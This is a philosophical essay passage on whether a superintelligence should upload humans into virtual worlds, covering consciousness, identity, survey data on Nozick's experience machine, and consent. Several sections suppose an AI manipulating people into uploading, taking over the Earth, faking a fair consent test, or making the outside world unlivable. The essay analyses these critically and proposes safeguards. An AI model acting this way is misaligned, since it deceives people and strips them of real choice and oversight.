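Keith Wiley and Randal Koene object that replacement speeds range smoothly from gradual to instant, with no plausible point at which the person would start to die. Weber answers that the same is true of trees and cars, so we already have to accept either a sharp limit that nobody can find or some borderline cases. This seems a fair reply. It makes preferring gradual replacement reasonable, though it doesn't prove that scanning and copying people kills them.

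If Weber is right, a person whose brain had been gradually replaced might still die if the superintelligence then copied the artificial brain onto another computer, because that would be scanning and copying. To avoid this, it would have to keep the artificial brain itself and connect it to the virtual world. Restoring someone from a backup would raise the same problem, so backups might not extend the original person's life.

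### What could a superintelligence find out?

A superintelligence could probably discover how much detail an emulation needs and whether a neuron does anything that a computer can't calculate. It could also run the experiments Schneider has in mind. If patients with early, imperfect chips lost their experience of colour even though the chips passed on every signal scientists thought mattered, that would show something was missing. Enough results like this might lead nearly everyone to accept one theory of consciousness.

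Even a superintelligence might not be able to settle whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers thinks that one could know every physical fact about a mouse and still not know what it is like to be one, and nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness. A superintelligence might have some evidence from its own case. If it was conscious and ran on a digital computer, it would know that digital computers can be conscious. It would have difficulty proving this to humans, because an unconscious machine could make the same claim.

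Identity may be harder, because people can agree on everything that happened to Dave and still disagree about whether he survived. If a further fact determines who he is, no known experiment would detect it. Otherwise, the superintelligence has to choose which relation to the original counts as survival. It could use its own view for everybody or apply each person's view to that person. Being more intelligent would help it see what each choice implies, but not necessarily which one to make.

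### How long would an upload have to live?

A superintelligence that can't settle these questions could still compare the possible gain with the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the upload is conscious, and *q* the probability that a conscious upload is the same person. If what matters is the person's expected years of conscious life, destructive uploading is worthwhile only if

*p* × *q* × upload years > biological years

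Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.6, though a follower of Seth or Schneider would choose much lower numbers. The product is 0.42, so the upload has to live about 2.4 times as long as the body would have.

How long the body would have lived depends on medicine. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). That estimate is obviously speculative, but Häggström's *full speed ahead*, which questions Bostrom's focus on people alive today, agrees that an aligned superintelligence would make radical life extension look very likely.

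| | Without better medicine | With superintelligent medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years in the body | 40 | 1,400 |
| Upload years needed to break even | 95 | 3,300 |
| The same for a moderately risk-averse person | 130 | 4,500 |
| Highest yearly risk of death at which uploading breaks even | 1% | 0.03% |
| Chance of dying during a ten-year wait | 22% | 0.7% |

The third row accounts for risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He uses a standard formula in which the value of *x* years grows as *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, so each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

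An upload might easily last more than 3,300 years. Bostrom mentions that uploads with regular backups could live vastly longer than his 1,400 years. If they lived for a million years, uploading would give more expected years even if *p* × *q* were only 0.0015. But the yearly risk would have to stay very low throughout, including the risk that the host changes its mind or loses a war. Backups on the host's own computers would not help much with either.

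Good medicine weakens the case for uploading soon, even if uploads last for millions of years, because someone who waits will probably still be alive to upload later. Without better medicine, a person has a 78% chance of surviving a ten-year wait, so the wait would have to raise *p* × *q* from 0.42 to 0.54 to be worthwhile. With superintelligent medicine, raising it to 0.423 would be enough. Even a century's wait would then carry only about a 7% risk of death, so it would be worthwhile if research raised the product to just over 0.45. Better hardware or a gentler procedure could plausibly do that.

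Bostrom makes the same point about delaying superintelligence itself. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

A benevolent superintelligence would have a further reason to wait before uploading everyone. If one upload is unconscious, others made in the same way probably are too. So if there is a 30% chance that uploads are unconscious, uploading 8 billion people at once would carry roughly a 30% chance of killing all of them, and the resulting programs would still report that it had gone well. Letting a few volunteers go first would limit the damage, but their cheerful reports wouldn't show that uploading was safe for others. Whether the superintelligence should let even one volunteer take the risk is a separate question about consent.

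### Safer ways into a virtual world

Someone who mainly wants to live in a virtual world could use immersive virtual reality instead of uploading. Their brain would stay alive, so there would be no new doubt about whether they were conscious or still the same person. With the medicine Bostrom imagines, they could expect to live there for about 1,400 years. They would mainly give up the chance to be copied or sped up.

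Copying without destruction is also safe for the original, but it does less than people hope, because the original remains in a body that can die. Only someone who agrees with Parfit, or thinks of copying as one person dividing into two, would feel that they had also gone to the virtual world. The copy would also be a second person claiming the original's money and marriage.

It is also uncertain whether a good enough copy is physically possible. The no-cloning theorem rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) regards it as an open scientific question whether this puts interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting a human brain. If such limits exist, greater intelligence wouldn't remove them.

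Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest method of uploading. He would happily choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. Gradual replacement mainly helps with the question of whether the upload is the same person. It doesn't answer Bekkers and Ciaunica, who think each replaced neuron removes a little of the person's mind, and it meets integrated information theory's conditions for consciousness only if the new parts have the right physical connections. The superintelligence could at least stop partway if a patient noticed something wrong.

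These options can be combined. A person could enter immersive virtual reality now, spend a few centuries there while the superintelligence studied consciousness, and then begin replacing neurons slowly if the results were good. Someone who is dying before the medicine is ready can't wait, and for them almost any chance of surviving as an upload may be better than none. But the superintelligence could instead preserve their brain without scanning it. It might later learn to revive the brain itself, which Chalmers thinks would be like waking from a long coma, and the person could then decide whether to upload.

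## Whether it would accept a person's choice to live in a virtual world

If uploads are conscious and people survive as them, a benevolent superintelligence might still turn someone away. It might think virtual life is bad for people even when they enjoy it, or doubt that the person really chose it. Philosophers have argued about the value of such a life since the 1970s, and some have run experiments.

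### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and asked whether we would plug in. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes on the brain and feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick's 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes some easy reasons to refuse. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. The customer plugs in for life and forgets having done so.

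Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine. He used this expectation to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism were true, the machine would offer the best life available, and refusing it would be a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. The argument would fail as a strict proof, because most people also value wealth, and someone who doesn't is not making a mistake.

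Nozick also tried to explain what someone in the machine would be missing. People want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine limits them to a world no deeper than its makers could invent.

A superintelligence could reject hedonism and still let people live in a virtual world. According to one popular rival to hedonism, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Most people want contact with reality, so living in a virtual world would be bad for them, but it would be good for the minority who want that life. A superintelligence that held this view would only need to find out whether the person asking wanted contact with reality.

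### What people choose when researchers ask them

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Of the 1,642 professional philosophers who responded in 2020, 77% would not enter the machine and 13% would, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

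The students who refused often gave reasons that the thought experiment had ruled out. About a third of them rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Some cited responsibilities to others, which Nozick had asked readers to ignore. In a 2018 study by Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39% of laypeople.

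People might also refuse because they prefer to stay where they are. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man explains that your entire life has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Of the students told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

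De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. But each version went to only 24 students, so the 13% is three people. Basil Smith, a critic, also pointed out that anyone who unplugs loses everybody they know, and a person who stays for that reason is being loyal rather than disliking change.

Weijers wrote a scenario in which neither option has the advantage of being the status quo. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for good, and 55% of the students thought he should choose the machine.

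But the machine would also make Boris much happier. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people could choose it for him and still think reality matters, if they thought the extra pleasure mattered more. Rowland therefore told 81 online volunteers that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the form had no option for "equally good". Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, though, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, which seems a reasonable defence.

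Whether people think they should move permanently into a virtual world depends a great deal on whom they would leave behind. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American volunteers whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should. A second group read that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and could not be contacted, and 68% of that group thought they should accept.

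| What people had to choose | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Nozick's machine | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| Staying in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 24 students | 46% |
| Staying, when real life is in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Staying, when real life is rich and in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| A happier machine life for Boris | About 80 students | 55% |
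| An equally happy machine life for Boris | 81 online volunteers | 10% |
| A permanent solitary machine | 140 online volunteers | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have gone into theirs | 101 online volunteers | 68% |

These answers are responses to imagined scenarios, come from small and mostly young or online samples, and change a lot with slight changes in wording. They suggest that most people care somewhat about living in reality but would give it up for enough happiness. A superintelligence therefore couldn't justify banning virtual life by claiming that no sensible person wants it, or pushing everyone into it by claiming that only happiness matters.

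Weijers also found that people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, though he warns that he tested many traits without correcting for chance findings. If the link is real, some of the people most eager to enter a virtual world would mainly want to stop suffering. A superintelligence with good medicine could treat their depression first and then ask them again.

### Shared worlds

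Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022) argues that virtual worlds are real. A virtual house is a pattern of bits in a computer, and it has effects, since people can meet in it, decorate it or lose it in a bet. Chalmers sees no reason why a house must be made of bricks to be real. On this view, someone who knowingly lives in a virtual world is not under an illusion.

He also thinks such worlds avoid most of the problems with Nozick's machine. The machine runs a program its customer chose in advance, and the customer is alone in it and doesn't know where they are. In a shared virtual world, people make real decisions and meet others who do the same. Two uploads who fall in love there really love each other, and an upload who gives up an evening to comfort a friend is being kind to a real person.

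Nozick's remaining objection is that people made the virtual world. Chalmers accepts that someone could reasonably prefer nature, but he doesn't think this makes virtual life worse for everyone. City dwellers already spend most of their time among things that other people designed. Some achievements, such as proving a theorem, would be just as real in a virtual world. Others, such as climbing a mountain, would mean less if the host set the mountain's height and caught everyone who fell.

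*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This is only limited evidence about uploading, because Second Life users can log out and did not give up their bodies to join.

A benevolent superintelligence could answer most of Nozick's objection through the design of its virtual worlds. It could put people in worlds with other real people, tell them where they are, leave events unscripted and let them call relatives who haven't uploaded. A superintelligence that wanted to save effort might instead give each person simulated friends, and much of Nozick's objection would then apply again.

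### Death, a shelter or a virtual palace

A person could want to enter a good virtual world and still not have meaningfully consented. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* prompted an argument about this in 2025. A commenter imagined an AI manoeuvring humanity into a choice between dying, living in whatever physical conditions the AI had left them (perhaps a bare shelter), and uploading to live a thousand times better. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading once they had thought about it, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best".

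The commenter seems right, although a grim choice doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient with gangrene who must choose between losing a leg and dying can still consent to amputation, because the surgeon isn't responsible for the gangrene. Likewise, a woman dying of cancer consents if she asks a superintelligence to upload her. But if her healthy neighbour asks for the same thing because the superintelligence is taking his planet and about to boil its oceans, the superintelligence is responsible for his situation, and he has only picked the least bad of the options it left him.

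Greenblatt mainly addresses a different question, whether the neighbour has died. Under his rule, a forced upload is a death if the person would reject it on reflection, even if they object only because they hate what happened to them afterwards. The rule also covers changes made without informed consent, if the person would find them about as bad as death or if the changes turn them into someone very different. His example is an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it.

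Consent and survival can therefore come apart, as some cases show.

| What happens | Has the person consented? | Is it a death under Greenblatt's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A dying person asks for an upload, knowing the risks | Yes | No |
| An AI takes the Earth, and a person chooses a virtual world over a shelter and is glad of it | Doubtful | No |
| An AI uploads someone by force, and they would accept it on reflection | No | No |
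| An AI uploads someone by force, and they would still reject it on reflection | No | Yes |
| A person agrees to upload, and the host then secretly gives them wildly different preferences | Not to the change | Yes |

Greenblatt is least sure about people who never agreed to be uploaded but would accept it after thinking about it. He is tempted to say that they haven't died, but he calls the matter messy and says either answer would make little difference to his estimates. The commenter thought that most people, with their current beliefs, would consider such an upload closer to death, and suggested an online poll. Another reader expected many people to find uploading more frightening than dying, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on.

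It also matters when the person reflects. If de Brigard is right, people tend to want to stay where they are, whether that is in their bodies or in a virtual world they have settled into. Only 16% of Weijers's students would have entered Nozick's machine, while about half of de Brigard's, who were asked to imagine they were already in one, would have stayed. Many people might therefore refuse an upload beforehand and approve of it a year later. A host that went by the later answer could justify uploading nearly anyone, and it would also be running the computer on which they reached that answer.

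The commenter thought an AI might reasonably tell people that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt replied that an AI with some kindness would more naturally follow a simple rule: don't upload people who regard it as death, unless there is nothing better to offer them. Keeping them physically alive would take few extra resources, so the AI would have little reason to upload them in the hope that they would later approve. The commenter doubted that a vastly superior mind would respect human wishes, and suspected that it would treat them more as people treat the wishes of trees, since people prune even the trees they are fond of.

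### An adviser that can predict the answer

The story *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), published online under the name Iceman, is about an AI that uploads nearly everybody, with their consent. The AI runs an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, and its goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. Its designer has forbidden it to upload anyone who doesn't agree, so it gets to know its players and uses whatever will persuade each of them, such as an argument, a friend or a bad week. As more people leave, ordinary society falls apart, and staying behind becomes harder. Most of the uploads are very happy.

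The story shows how little a rule protects people if it requires only a yes, though it is no evidence of how persuasive a real AI would be. Survey data also suggest that one of the AI's methods could work. In Weijers's experiment, the share of people who would refuse the machine dropped from 58% to 32% once family and friends had gone. If the two groups were comparable, that change would win over nearly half of those who would otherwise refuse. A superintelligence could therefore persuade the most popular people first, and many others could then follow because those people were gone.

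Before accepting a patient's consent as valid, doctors usually want to know that the patient understands what will happen to them, including the parts nobody is sure about, and is well enough to think it through. The patient also needs an acceptable alternative, freedom from pressure and manipulation, and a chance to change their mind for as long as that is possible.

A superintelligence could meet most of these conditions better than any doctor. It could patiently explain uploading in terms each person understood, treat a fever or depression before asking for a decision, and keep the Earth habitable so that saying no was a real option. Manipulation would be much harder to rule out, even if the superintelligence never lied.

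Suppose a superintelligence could explain uploading to a woman named Anna in a thousand honest ways. They differ in what comes first, which examples they use and whether she hears them in the morning or late at night. She would say yes after 600 of them and no after the other 400, and the superintelligence knows which explanations lead to which answer. Whichever one it picks, it has chosen her answer, even though everything it says is true. Saying nothing wouldn't avoid this, because it can also predict what she would do then.

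The problem is that the adviser can choose the conversation after seeing how each one would end. Prediction alone does no harm, since you are still the one refusing oysters even if your friend knows you will. The adviser could instead pick one of the thousand conversations at random, but then whether Anna kept her body would depend on chance.

A better rule would be to act on a yes only when the person would say yes after nearly every honest explanation, including one by a clever opponent of uploading. Anna would stay in her body for now, and the adviser could ask again in ten years. Somebody who had wanted to upload for decades and would agree after 990 out of a thousand explanations could go ahead. The adviser's ability to predict people would then protect them, because it could check whether their answer depends on the wording, which no human doctor can do.

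This test requires someone to decide which explanations are honest, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the adviser had run it or just announced the result. It also works only if the adviser wants a fair answer. An agent that preferred everyone to upload, perhaps because it wanted the sunlight, could easily make the test look fair.

A cautious superintelligence might also let people try virtual life before deciding. But the trial itself can persuade them to stay. After six months in a pleasant virtual world, an applicant is, like de Brigard's students, deciding whether to leave virtual life rather than whether to enter it. It would be fairer to have people return to their ordinary lives for a while before giving a final answer.

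### Why it might refuse a willing person

Even perfect consent covers only the person who gives it and the risks that person can imagine. A benevolent superintelligence might trust itself to run uploads well but not trust a company or government to do so. Whoever runs the computers has almost complete power over the people on them, and an upload may have no way to escape a cruel host, even by dying. Prisoners run at a thousand times normal speed would experience a thousand years of captivity for every year outside.

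Anyone's consent to that risk would be hard to accept, however well informed they were. A superintelligence could deal with the risk by inspecting other hosts or by doing all the hosting itself. Either would restrict where people could upload without stopping them from uploading. Doing all the hosting itself would also leave everyone dependent on one host, which is reassuring only if that host is benevolent and stays that way.

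Copies raise a different problem. Suppose Dave, an upload who dislikes filling in forms, makes a copy of himself every Monday morning to do the paperwork and has it deleted that evening. Each copy remembers agreeing to this. But when Dave agreed, he knew only that one of them would be deleted, and by the afternoon the copy knows that it is the one. A host that took consent seriously would have to ask the copy again in the evening and let it live if it had changed its mind. The host would then need the means to support a growing number of copies, so it might reasonably forbid such arrangements from the start.

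Uploads might also create new minds. Someone who rules an imaginary kingdom may want subjects who really admire them, and a sadist may want victims who really suffer. Bostrom calls harm done to conscious beings inside a computer "mind crime". A resident whose allotment could run five billion uploads could tyrannise a population more than half the size of humanity.

A person's consent to live in a virtual world can't justify harming conscious characters created there, since those characters haven't consented. Preventing such harm is probably the best reason a benevolent superintelligence could have for limiting what willing people do. It justifies supervising virtual worlds, but only rarely keeping people out of them. The superintelligence could let residents create as many unfeeling characters as they liked, but require its permission for anything that might be conscious.

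### A separate universe for each person

Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* (2019) proposes that an AI run a separate simulated universe for each person, adapted to that person alone. Even if an AI could find out exactly what every human wanted, their wishes would conflict, and nobody knows a good way to combine them into one set of goals. With separate universes, the AI wouldn't have to combine them.

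Giving each person their own virtual world has advantages. One person could live under strict religious law and another in a world where nobody had heard of religion, and neither would have to persuade or outvote the other. People who wanted to rule others could do so without ruling anyone real. The AI would have to understand one person at a time, which seems easier than finding a compromise for eight billion. People who liked each other's company could presumably still share a world.

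Many wishes, however, are about other people. A missionary wants to convert actual unbelievers. A man whose wife has left him may want her back, while she never wants to see him again. The AI could give him a convincing replacement, but he would either be deceived or know she was a replacement. Volunteers in Weijers's survey were much more willing to leave reality once their real friends had left it, which suggests that friends are a large part of why many people want to stay in reality.

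Those replacements also bring back the problem of created minds. If the people in a personal universe feel nothing, its owner is alone, much like the customer in Nozick's tank. If they do feel, they are persons, and the universe is no longer personal. They would need protection from the owner and a way out. Their wishes would also conflict with the owner's and with one another's, so every such world would have the problem that Yampolskiy wanted to avoid.

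The AI could try to avoid this by creating people who sincerely want the life they are given. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the uploads live among minds that the AI has made to suit them, and everyone seems happy with the arrangement. But the AI learns nothing from the agreement of a mind it could design to agree. Something between the two extremes may be possible, such as characters who are good company for an evening but feel nothing. The AI would then need to know which programs are conscious, which nobody yet knows.

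Personal universes might therefore work best as places to visit. People could spend their days in a world shared with others who had also chosen it, and visit a private world for dragons, battles and absolute rule, where no one else could suffer.

### The right to leave

Someone in immersive virtual reality can leave by waking up, provided that the host has looked after their body. Destructive scanning leaves no body to wake up in, so for an upload, leaving would have to mean something else, such as seeing and acting in the physical world through a robot, or moving to another host if there is one. A superintelligence might eventually be able to grow a new body and shape its brain to match the upload, but that would raise the same doubts about whether the person survives the move.

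An upload might also want to stop existing. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doesn't count it as extinction if well-informed humans choose to stop existing when they could have continued. A host that accepted such decisions would have to delete the person's backups too, or it could still restart them. A waiting period or the option of a long pause would help with people who ask during a crisis. If the person still asked after years of good treatment, refusing would mean holding them in the virtual world against their will.

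Residents can only use a right to leave if they know they are in a virtual world. People in Nozick's machine forget that they are in it, so they would never ask to leave. A host that offered this kind of forgetting would have to send someone occasionally to explain the situation and offer a way out, as the man in the black jacket does in de Brigard's scenario. Not everyone would welcome these visits. Nozick's original machine let people out every two years, and 9% of those who refused it in Weijers's test said, in effect, that coming out so often would be depressing. Residents could perhaps choose how long to wait between visits.

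A benevolent superintelligence should probably refuse a request to be locked into a virtual world forever, even from someone who passed every test of consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because respecting their choices loses its point if one choice ends all the others. The same argument applies to permanent confinement in a virtual world, and more strongly, since it might last a million years.

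The host would also have to fix the dates of the visits in advance, because if it can predict its residents, it could always send each one on a day when they would decline to leave the virtual world for good. It would have to keep the outside world worth returning to as well. When the alternative was prison, 21 of the 24 students in de Brigard's study said they would stay in the machine. A host could get much the same result without forbidding anyone to leave, by letting the outside world become unlivable.
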